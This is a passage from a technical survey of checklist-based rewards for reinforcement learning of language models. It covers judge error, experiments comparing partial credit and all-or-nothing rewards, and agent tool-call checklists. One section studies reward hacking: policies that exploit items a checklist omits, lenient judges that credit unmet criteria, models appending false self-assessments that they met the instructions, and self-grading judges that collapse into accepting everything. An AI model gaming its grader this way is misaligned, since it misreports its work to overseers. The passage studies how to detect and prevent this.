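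The result for an incomplete response depends on how many items it meets. The next table applies the second condition to the 20B judge and a six-item list. The right side of the condition is $1 - 0.662 = 0.338$.

| Items met | Expected pass rate | Left side of the condition | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.12 | yes |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | yes |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.27 | yes |
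| 3 | 0.58 | 0.38 | no |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.50 | no |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.64 | no |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because $1/(4K)$ is the largest possible variance. The true variance is usually smaller, so a pass rate that fails the condition can still be the more accurate reward. In the last three rows, though, the pass rate is still the worse reward. With three items met, its exact expected error is about 0.36, above 0.338. With five met, the squared bias alone is 0.60, and a longer list would reduce only the variance, so the pass rate would remain the worse reward for such a response however many items the list had.

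Dash and colleagues report that a simpler condition, which considers only bias, holds for 81.5% of the sampled responses, but nearly all of these must be complete responses or total failures, for which partial credit makes no difference. For an incomplete response, the condition is $\alpha'\Delta \le q' - q$, so with the 20B judge $\Delta$ can be at most 0.09. On a list of ten items or fewer, an incomplete response therefore satisfies the condition only if it meets no items.

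The theory is also approximate because the judge's errors are not independent. A judge that favors fluent responses may wrongly pass several of a response's items at once. If the verdicts on any two items had a correlation of 0.3, averaging six of them would reduce the variance by a factor of 2.4 instead of 6. However, the theorem probably overstates the harm from bias, because it uses the same baseline for every reward, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's average. If all eight responses meet five of six items, they all receive about the same undeserved credit, and most of it cancels.

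The reward differences that remain in such a group are mostly noise, and standard GRPO magnifies them by dividing by the standard deviation. *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's training recipe, describes this problem in a search task where a judge gives partial credit for partly correct answers. In a group of 16 responses, if 15 score the same and one scores higher, that one gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it is ahead by 0.1 or by 1.0. Held-out scores ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 over the run without the division, and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

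### Training Command R7B

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, for 500 steps on instructions from a collection of 56,339 prompts. The conditions in these prompts belong to the same 25 types as IFEval's, so code could grade them exactly. These exact grades provide an upper reference for the learned rewards. The policies trained with judges never received the exact grades.

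| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 | 27.3 |
| Pass rate, GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 | 28.7 |
| Pass rate, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 | 28.5 |
| Exact checks | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 | 28.0 |

Training with the larger judge produced about three-quarters of the improvement that exact checks did. That is a strong result for generated checklists and a fallible judge, although the policy was trained on the kinds of condition that the benchmark tests. Mathematics scores didn't fall, even though the training data contained no mathematics. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the small gains on them are weak evidence of improvement.

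Supervised finetuning on responses from a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, raised the IFEval score to 81.9 but lowered MATH500 to 83.6 and AIME 2024 to 31.8. Reinforcement learning with the 20B judge did better on every benchmark, even though the judge is much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B.

Some of the training instructions may have been faulty. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA describes the instruction-following data in the same Llama-Nemotron collection as noisy because it is synthetic. NVIDIA filtered the data from 56,000 samples to 40,000. Dash and colleagues don't mention a comparable filter, and a cleaner set might have improved all the results.

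### Whether to improve the list or the judge

A second experiment varied the checklist source and the judge separately. To save computing time, Dash and colleagues compared the resulting policies after 200 steps. The table shows their IFEval scores, which started at 73.9.

| Source of the checklist | Untrained policy as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 75.1 | 81.0 |
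| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| True conditions from the dataset | – | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Training with exact checks reached 87.2 after the same number of steps. The 120B judge came within 0.6 points of that when the checklist was the true conditions, so most of the remaining loss with DeepSeek-R1's lists came from the lists rather than the judge. With the 20B judge, replacing the policy's own lists with DeepSeek-R1's added 7.3 points, more than replacing the judge with the 120B model (5.9 points).

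A weak judge can still cancel the benefit of a good checklist. Training did not improve the policy when its untrained version graded responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists. Letting the policy grade itself as it learns requires further safeguards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in such rewards, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. A grader's false positives can therefore do more damage in training than in evaluation.

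A stronger judge also helped most with the worst lists. Replacing the 20B judge with the 120B judge added 5.9 points with the policy's own lists, 1.6 with DeepSeek-R1's and 0.7 with the true conditions. A capable judge may be able to infer what a badly worded item is meant to test, but it can't add a requirement that the list omits.

Developers can also train both the model that writes the checklists and the judge that applies them. For *AdvancedIF*, Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to write checklists from thousands of expert examples. The model's agreement with experts' checklists rose from an F1 score of 0.639 to 0.790, where 1 is perfect. Meta then trained a judge on people's item-by-item verdicts, first by imitation and then by rewarding verdicts that matched theirs. The judge's F1 score rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's, a stronger reasoning model. Meta describes the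 trained judge as harder to exploit but doesn't report how much it improved the policy's benchmark scores.

### A checklist or one verdict

The theory implies that checklists should help most when a holistic judge is unreliable. To test this, Dash and colleagues trained additional policies with a single yes/no verdict on the whole response as the reward.

| Judge | IFEval, checklist | IFEval, one verdict |
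|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | 85.6 |

The checklist led by 3.4 points with the weaker judge and trailed by 0.6 with the stronger one. The second gap is about three prompts, so it is best read as a tie. With the stronger judge, the checklist policy did better on MATH500 (90.2 against 88.0) and slightly better on AIME 2024 (40.0 against 39.2). Dash and colleagues suggest that partial credit gives more informative feedback where partial progress matters. But neither policy trained on mathematics, so any effect on these scores would have to be indirect.

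The tie is surprising because the 120B judge rejected 45% of the responses that passed every exact check. Some of these rejections were justified, which partly explains the tie. For example, one instruction requires two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase. A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the exact checks, but a holistic judge may classify both books as political fiction and reject it. The measured sensitivity therefore understates how useful the holistic judge is, and the theorem's estimates favour the checklist too much.

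The checklist reward also differs from the holistic reward in two ways, since it both splits the instruction into items and gives partial credit. A run that used the checklist but rewarded only responses that satisfied every item would have shown which difference mattered.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) provides part of the missing comparison, for reasoning questions. It trained policies with GRPO on three rewards: whether the final answer was right, a single holistic rating, and a score built from yes/no criteria. The first reward was often 0 for a whole group of responses. The holistic rating allowed intermediate scores but was noisy. The criteria gave the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Since the holistic rating also gave partial credit, the advantage of the criteria can't come from partial credit alone.

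### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

For instruction following, *AdvancedIF* compares three ways to turn the same verdicts into a reward. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 for strict success and 0 otherwise, the partial-credit reward is the pass rate, and the mixed reward is the average of the two. The table shows strict success on the benchmark.

| Reward | One complex request | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
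|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Mixed | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |
| Partial credit | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |

All-or-nothing did best on average, but the other two rows may contain errors. The paper gives the mixed reward an average of 55.7%, but its three results average 52.8%. The printed average matches the first result in the row, so one of the two may be a copying error. Partial credit apparently made the model 11 points worse at single requests and 13 points better at following earlier turns, which is odd. If the two scores were swapped, the pattern would be more plausible and the average would stay the same.

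Meta offers two explanations. The all-or-nothing reward matches how the benchmark scores responses, and partial credit may add noise because the judge makes mistakes on individual items. The second explanation is incomplete, since one mistaken "no" takes away 1/6 of the partial credit for a response that meets all six items on a checklist, but all of its all-or-nothing reward.

At the 20B judge's error rates, and assuming its errors are independent, a complete response to a six-item instruction has an expected pass rate of 0.87, and a response that meets five items has 0.77. With all-or-nothing rewards, the averages are 0.44 and 0.14. The difference is three times as large, but so is the noise, so both rewards separate the two responses about equally well. If the judge were right on 98% of items, all-or-nothing rewards would separate them better. However, all-or-nothing rewards can't usefully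 compare a response that meets two items with one that meets three, because each would earn a reward less than 2% of the time. Partial credit should therefore suit a policy that rarely succeeds, while all-or-nothing rewards should suit a policy that often comes close and has an accurate judge.

In a small test, *Autorubric* (2026) used partial credit to train a model on about 320 single-turn *AdvancedIF* prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass over the data, then declined. A check with new responses and another judge also suggested an improvement but was inconclusive. Grading for the whole run cost about $12, so developers can at least try partial credit cheaply.

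### Rewards in 2026 training recipes

Developers who published their training recipes in 2026 mostly kept the checklists but moved away from plain partial credit. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. One part of the training uses writing, planning and summarizing tasks with an average of 21.8 checklist items each, and the policy earns a reward only if a judge passes every item. According to the report, this produced complete successes more often than averaging the items or mixing the two rewards, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

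Beam's other instruction-following tasks are also scored all-or-nothing. Where code can check the conditions, a response must pass the code check and also satisfy a judge that it addresses the request. When code was the only check, the model learned to avoid the underlying task. Beam's score on IFBench rose by 24.7% during reinforcement learning, which included all of these tasks.

*Rufus-Air* uses the same strict rule with GRPO and raised a 106-billion-parameter model's scores substantially.

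| Benchmark | Before instruction-following training | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |

The recipe's data makes a strict reward practical. Its single requests have two to six conditions, and its conversations have 2.7 items on average. Amazon removed tasks that the policy solved in more than 80% of eight attempts and tasks that a stronger model couldn't solve in four attempts. It also sampled 16 responses per task instead of Soft-RLVR's eight. For a task that the policy completes 5% of the time, this reduces the share of groups without a success from 66% to 44%.

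A compromise is to give partial credit and add a bonus for completing the list. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained NVIDIA's model with the reward

$$r = \frac{c + 0.5\,a}{1.5}$$

where $c$ is the pass rate and $a$ is 1 if the response meets every item and 0 otherwise. Five items out of six earn 0.56 and all six earn 1, so the last item is worth four times as much as any other. On a list of 20 items, it is worth eleven times as much. The policy still receives feedback when no response in the group is complete, but stopping one item short becomes expensive.

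With this reward, the share of ComplexConstraints tasks that the model completed rose from 27.3% to 35.5%. Its scores rose from 50.6% to 58.3% on AdvancedIF, from 72.3% to 76.8% on IFBench and from 58.3% to 66.6% on MultiChallenge. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the training responses, while Claude Opus 5.5 or code graded the test responses, so the model had not simply learned to satisfy its training grader. But Mehta and Chen didn't train with any other reward on the same data, so the gains don't show that the bonus was better than the alternatives. Mehta and Chen also work for Surge AI, which sells such data.

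### Whether stronger judges make checklists unnecessary

The two rewards tied with GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that a good enough judge doesn't need a checklist. Judges have improved a great deal since then, and IFEval's conditions are few and explicit enough for a strong model to identify without one. For such instructions, a checklist generated from the same text probably adds little.

However, a correct checklist still helped the 120B judge in Dash and colleagues' other results. With the true conditions as the checklist, the policy reached 86.6 on IFEval after 200 steps, compared with 85.6 with holistic verdicts in the main comparison. The difference is only about five prompts, but the checklist policy appears to have needed fewer steps. The generated checklists trailed the holistic judge because they were imperfect, which is a reason to try improving them before abandoning them.

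The advantage should also be larger when a list contains criteria that the judge would not produce on its own. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, judged RubricBench's pairs far better with human-written checklists than with its own. Mehta and Chen used expert-written lists even though their judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is far stronger than either of Dash and colleagues' judges. Neither they nor Reflection reports results for a holistic reward from the same judge on the same tasks, so it is not yet known how much the lists contributed to their models' progress.

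## When the checklist score rises and the responses do not improve

A policy can raise its checklist score without writing better responses if the checklist omits something important or the judge credits a response for criteria it does not meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested these two weaknesses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses, but its grades were not used in training.

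If the panel rejects items that the training judge accepted, the judge is too lenient. If the panel prefers a response when given the checklist but not without it, the checklist probably leaves something out. When a policy grades itself, training can also raise its score by making its grading more lenient.

### Requirements missing from the list

Early RLCF policies sometimes wrote overviews instead of responses. An overview of a cover letter could mention the job, the applicant's experience and the closing line, and so satisfy a checklist item on each, without being a letter anyone could send. To address this, RLCF added a universal item that asks for a direct and fitting response. According to *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, an earlier project dealt with a similar problem by adding three fixed instructions to every case.

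The universal item's influence depends on the rest of the list. It makes up 36% of the total weight for the sentence with "dense" but only 19% for the question about dyspraxia, so a dyspraxia overview that failed this item and satisfied the other five would still score 81%. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report a run without the universal item, so it isn't clear how much it helped.

One general item can't cover everything else that a list omits. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Their panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the starting model's response on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

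A plausible explanation is that the checklists mostly rewarded responses for including things, such as facts or disclaimers. These items carried about 90% of the weight, while items about errors or things to avoid carried less than 9%. Errors are harder to list than inclusions, because nobody can anticipate every way a response might mislead. During training, the share of inclusion items that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of satisfied items about errors or things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became 2.8 times as long.

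However, in the comparison without checklists, the panel's instructions were to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Without these instructions, the panel might have shown a smaller preference for the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't test whether more checklist items about errors would have prevented the decline.

Some remedies change how the items count toward the score. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality get worse while the total score rises, partly because the policy favours aspects with many items. Their method compares responses on each aspect separately and uses overall preferences to infer new criteria for aspects that the checklist omits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead groups the items and requires a response to satisfy every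 item in a group, so it can't make up for failing one by satisfying the others.

### Testing a list before training

RubricArmor looks for missing requirements before the policy can exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, start with a directly generated list and repeat the following steps:

1. A language model writes a response that should satisfy every item but fail the task, and describes the defect.
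2. The judge grades the response to confirm that it gets full marks.
3. A second judge, which doesn't see the list, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. If it is, another model revises the list.
5. The revision replaces the old list only if the bad response now fails at least one item and a reviewing model approves the changes.

The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The original checklist checks only the name, so the response gets full marks. The repaired checklist also checks the location.

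Yang and colleagues tested the lists on nine sets of response pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and half credit for ties. The better response won 77.1% of the time with RubricArmor, 74.0% with the best competing method and 70.1% with direct lists. The lists hardly grew, with the average on JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks, rising from 4.4 items to 4.7.

It was important that the model write a deliberately bad response. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote a response to satisfy the checklist but didn't try to include a defect.

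Some of the improvement may have little to do with exploits. RubricArmor's items must include the facts needed for grading, so several rounds of revision also give the model more chances to work out the right answer. Accuracy rose by almost 13 points on JudgeBench's mathematics questions but by only four on the chat pairs from RM-Bench. Models that already wrote good checklists also gained less on JudgeBench overall. GLM-5.1 improved from 85.4% to 86.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 62.1% to 73.6%.

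The lists also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained three policies on 2,000 WildChat requests, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows the win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Lists used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
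| Direct | 32.9 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| ChasingTail (best competing method) | 40.0 | 31.9 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

RubricArmor has a clear advantage over ChasingTail only after the corrections for length and style. Yang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since longer and more heavily formatted responses are a common way to gain undeserved reward. They didn't measure how often the policies exploited the checklists during training.

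The method requires many model calls for each list, though only once, before training. The same model does everything except the grading, so when it attacks a list it may overlook the same defects it overlooked when writing it. If it mistakes a harmless feature for a serious defect, the repaired list can penalize good responses.

### Judges that accept too much

A complete checklist doesn't help if the judge accepts items that the response fails. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 steps and identified the items the training judge had newly accepted. They calculated the weighted share of these items that all three panel members rejected.

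| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New acceptances rejected, medicine | New acceptances rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% to 83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the panel judged most of the policy's newly gained credit to be wrong. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase on medical questions, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

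Results on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its improvement. But about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight is also on criteria that reward including something, so this result is little evidence about requirements that such lists tend to omit.

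The panel can also be wrong, so some of the acceptances it rejected may have been correct. On answers that experts had graded, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members all scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once.

In 36% of 53,447 wrong acceptances, the checklist item had several requirements and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response didn't state. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in similar proportions. Splitting compound items should help with the first kind, while the other two require more exact wording or a better judge.

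*MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a related mistake, in which judges give high scores to empty assurances, generic safety advice or cautious qualifications when the required content is missing. Policies can also learn to add claims that their responses meet the instructions. Liu and Wang used GRPO to train a policy with rewards from Rubric-ARM, the checklist writer and judge trained in turns. On IFEval, the policy ended 133 of 541 responses with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these endings included such a claim. The starting model ended 10 responses with a summary or self-assessment, one of which included such a claim.

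The additions caused some responses to fail their prompts' conditions. The policy failed 63% of the conditions on capitalization, and its share of fully successful prompts rose by 12 points under lenient grading, which also tests a response without its first or last line. Policies trained with Liu and Wang's own judges, which can run code, made at most two explicit claims of success. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, *AdvancedIF* had reported similar self-evaluations and proposed checklist items to discourage them.

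*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of checklist items at each training step, which should make it harder for the policy to rely on one badly judged item. Dropping items doesn't correct the judge or add a missing requirement.

If a stronger judge is too expensive, a developer can at least try to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes responses $o$ with the checklist $C$ in its prompt, and they compare the probabilities that it gives these responses with and without the list:

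$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{\text{length of } o}\right]$$

The value is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to respond to the instruction $x$ as if it had seen the checklist. In all four main runs, the value peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

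### Policies that grade themselves

Using the policy as its own judge saves the cost of running a second model, and it is possible even when no stronger judge is available. The risk is that every update to the policy also changes the judge. If $R_\theta(y)$ is the score that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to its own response $y$, the direction that increases the average score has two parts:

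$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second gives higher scores to the responses that the policy already writes, and it is zero when the judge is separate. When the policy and judge share parameters, the score for a Paris response that contains the word "travel" can rise from 2/3 to 3/3 either because the policy stops using the word or because the judge stops marking it as a failure.

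Dash and colleagues use "always-yes collapse" for the extreme case, in which the judge accepts every item. All responses to an instruction then get the same reward, so GRPO has no learning signal. Because the policy and the judge share parameters, the model may also be overconfident when it judges the responses it generates most easily.

In an unprotected run, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 steps. The score had stayed almost unchanged when the judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy, so the large loss seems to come from letting the judge change along with the policy.

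Soft-SVeRL, the protected version, adds four stabilizers:

- **Repeated votes.** The model grades each item several times, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are "yes". With three votes, all three must agree. With eight, six are enough.
- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a judge on items with known answers and earns a reward for each correct verdict.
- **Replayed examples.** Items from the policy's recent responses become further training examples for the judge. An item counts as a "yes" if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and as a "no" if at most 37.5% are. The method discards the rest.
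- **A penalty on "yes" votes.** If a response fails at least one item, training discourages the "yes" votes that the model gave to any of its items.

The labelled examples provide an outside standard but come from a fixed set. The replayed examples reflect the policy's current mistakes, but their labels are the model's own votes, so the model trains on any error it makes consistently. The penalty is also crude. Dash and colleagues describe it as applying to items with mixed votes, but their selection rule also includes items with unanimous "yes" votes. If a response meets two requirements and fails a third, the penalty can therefore discourage two correct verdicts.

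They tested several combinations in runs of 100 steps.

| Training | Votes per item | Penalty weight | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 73.9 |
| Labelled examples | 3 | 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Labelled examples | 3 | 0.1 | 75.6 |
| Labelled and replayed examples | 3 | not specified | 76.3 |
| Labelled and replayed examples | 8 | not specified | 77.0 |

A smaller penalty worked better, which is to be expected if the penalty also suppresses correct verdicts. More votes probably help because requiring all three votes to be "yes" is strict. If the model correctly answers "yes" 87% of the time and its votes are independent, a satisfied item passes 66% of the time with three votes and 93% with eight.

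Each change added less than one point, so the order of the variants is uncertain. No run left out the penalty or the labelled examples altogether, so their separate effects are unknown. The runs were also only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, and they don't show that the stabilizers would prevent a collapse over 400 steps.

The best self-grading variant gained 3.1 points. Soft-RLVR gained 8.5 and 10.1 points with its two outside judges, in runs twice as long, and half of either gain would still be more than 3.1 points. An outside judge is therefore the better choice where one is affordable. Self-grading also still needs labelled examples from outside.

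### Lists that change during training

A checklist that works well at first can become less useful as the policy improves. *RARE* (2026) tracked when all eight responses in a group first got full marks on each original item, which meant the item could no longer help rank them. More and more items reached this point during training. In a test on three styles of video production, *RARE* trained two copies of the same policy for 20 steps, one with the old checklist and one with a revised checklist. The copy trained with the revised checklist finished with higher scores in all three styles.

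At every training step, *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates the model that writes the checklists. The policy and the list writer share a base model, and each has its own small set of added parameters. For each question, the policy writes several answers and the list writer writes several lists. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer on every list, and an answer's reward is its average score. Since the judge doesn't change, the policy can't raise its score by making the grading more lenient.

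A list earns its own reward, with equal weight on four qualities:

- It separates the answers, as measured by the standard deviation of their scores.
- Its items cover different things.
- It resembles an existing list for the question.
- It helps the policy revise its answers so that they score higher on the existing list.

The last two qualities prevent the writer from choosing criteria only because they separate the answers. For example, an item on the number of paragraphs might separate them very well but have nothing to do with medical advice.

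Ding and colleagues trained on HealthBench questions, whose existing checklists come from doctors. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B. The two medical columns give the percentage of available points, and the last column gives strict success.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
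| Then fixed lists from doctors | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Then EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Then EvoRubrics without existing lists | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

With the fixed lists, the policy improved on the benchmark it had trained for but got worse on the other two. EvoRubrics improved all three. A frozen list writer also did better than the doctors' fixed lists, though not as well as the full method, so some of the advantage comes from having a model write new lists. With Qwen3-8B, EvoRubrics had a smaller lead over fixed lists, scoring 42.3 to their 38.3 on HealthBench Hard and 63.0 to their 58.3 on FollowBench.

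The version without existing checklists rewards the checklist writer when revised answers score higher on its own checklist. The writer can earn that reward with easy items, a risk that *Think-with-Rubrics* also describes for models that write their own checklist before answering. This version did well on HealthBench Hard but fell far below the base model on FollowBench. The imitation stage had already caused nine points of that drop.

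DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the judge in the final evaluation, so the policies may have learned to score well with that particular judge. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

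## Checklists for agents that use tools over several turns

Most checklists grade one finished response. An agent, meaning a model that acts by calling tools such as search engines or booking systems, may take dozens of steps before its final reply, and that reply may not show what went wrong along the way. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count the characters in two text files and set a ticket's priority based on the counts. The agent ran the count on the folder's name and never learned the two numbers, but it set the correct priority by luck, so a checklist for the end result would have passed it.

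An agent's checklist therefore needs items about tool calls as well as the reply. It also has to allow for timing, because an item that is unmet at step 3 may not be due until step 8. For this reason, *Web-Shepherd* (2025), which grades web agents after each action, allows the answer "In Progress" as well as "Yes" and "No". Some items also depend on others. For example, an agent can't report a price correctly before looking it up. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds tool-call items, timing and dependencies into the training reward.

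### Writing a list from a recorded conversation

In CM2, a turn starts with a user's message and ends with the agent's reply. In between, the agent may take several steps, in which it reasons, calls tools and reads the results. GPT-5 reads a recorded conversation and writes a separate checklist for each turn. This costs about $0.10 per conversation, or roughly $800 for the 8,000 conversations set aside for reinforcement learning. All the conversations are synthetic. Filtering by rules and by GPT-5 had already reduced an initial 310,000 to 30,000.

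The published example comes from a conversation about buying a van. The user apparently wanted a caption with hashtags, but only if the payment stayed within $500.

| Part of the item | Van example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the assistant propose cheaper options or adjustments instead of writing a caption? |
| Evidence | The passage in the recorded reply that reports a payment above $500 and turns to alternatives |
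| Focus | The final reply |
| Pass condition | The reply offers at least one way to lower the cost, such as a smaller van or a longer term, and has no caption or hashtags |
| Failure examples | The assistant writes the caption anyway, or offers no alternative |
| Prerequisite | Item D1 |
| Weight | 0.2 of the turn's total |
| Must pass for the conversation to continue | Yes |

The paper doesn't print D1. The labelling prompt requires every prerequisite to concern a tool's result, so D1 probably checks that the agent obtained the payment from a tool. The same prompt asks for one condition per item, but this item has two: the alternative and the missing caption.

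The last field is necessary because the user's messages are recorded and can't adapt to what the agent does. If the recorded user chooses the smaller van, for example, that message doesn't fit a conversation in which the agent never suggested one. Training therefore stops the conversation when the agent fails an item with this flag.

### When an item pays

After every step, a judge answers each item on the turn's list. An item $c$ pays at step $s$ only if three things are true:

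$$r_{s,c} = \mathbf{1}[\text{prerequisites met before } s] \cdot \mathbf{1}[c \text{ not met before } s] \cdot \mathbf{1}[c \text{ met after } s]$$

Suppose the van turn has three checklist items. D1 is whether the agent obtained the payment from a tool (weight 0.5), D2 is whether the reply reports that the payment exceeds $500 (weight 0.3), and D3 is the published item (weight 0.2). D2 and D3 depend on D1. Everything except D3 is invented for this example.

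| Step | Agent's action | Items newly met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the van's price | none | 0 |
| 2 | Calculates the payment with a loan tool | D1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Repeats the same calculation | none | 0 |
| 4 | Reports the payment and suggests a cheaper van | D2, D3 | 0.5 |

The repeated calculation adds no reward because the agent has already received credit for D1. An agent that guessed the payment and wrote the same reply would get a reward of 0 for the turn, even though the judge might answer "yes" to D2 and D3. The prerequisite rule can also be too strict. An agent that calls two tools in one step gets no credit for the second result if it depends on the first, because the prerequisite has to hold before the step begins.

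The reward for a whole conversation is the average over its $L$ turns, where $w_{t,c}$ is the weight of item $c$ in turn $t$:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{s}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\, r_{t,s,c}$$

If the agent earns 1.0 in this turn and 0.6 in the next, $R$ is 0.8. But $L$ counts only the turns in the agent's own run. If the agent misses only D3 in the first turn, it earns 0.8 and the conversation stops, so $R$ is again 0.8. Unless the code counts the missing turns as zeros, failing a mandatory item can therefore give the same $R$ as continuing.

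Strict prerequisites also make some judging errors more damaging. If the judge never recognizes that D1 is met, the turn scores 0 instead of 1.0, whereas a plain weighted sum would still give 0.5. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules for single responses. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cancelling all credit when a prerequisite fails led to an average score of 64.0 on three benchmarks, below the 66.4 for ignoring prerequisites. The paper's own method, which keeps 20% of the credit after a strong prerequisite fails and 60% after a weak one, reached 72.6. A single error matters less in CM2 because its judge grades every item again after the next step, but nobody has tested the softer rule in CM2. *Mr.LHDR* (2026) uses the strict rule to evaluate research agents, and checklists for images have similar dependencies between questions.

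### One reward per conversation, turn or step

The same item rewards can train the agent in three ways. GRPO can compare whole conversations and give every step in a conversation the same advantage. It can compare individual turns, so that a good second turn earns credit even after a poor first one. Or it can reward individual steps. In this last version, Zhang and colleagues also give an item's reward to every earlier step at which the item's prerequisites were already met, because satisfying an item may take several steps.

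On held-out conversations, the policy rewarded at each step improved fastest at first, followed by the one rewarded at each turn. Both later collapsed, the step-level policy earlier and more severely, while the policy rewarded once per conversation kept improving. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep many criteria but give only one reward per conversation, a strategy they call "sparse in assignment; dense in criteria".

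They attribute this to mistakes by the judge and the simulated tools, which affect training more directly when the reward is finer. But averaging over items reduces independent errors. If the judge is wrong about each of 20 equally weighted items 10% of the time, independently, the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.3 for one item to 0.07 for the average.

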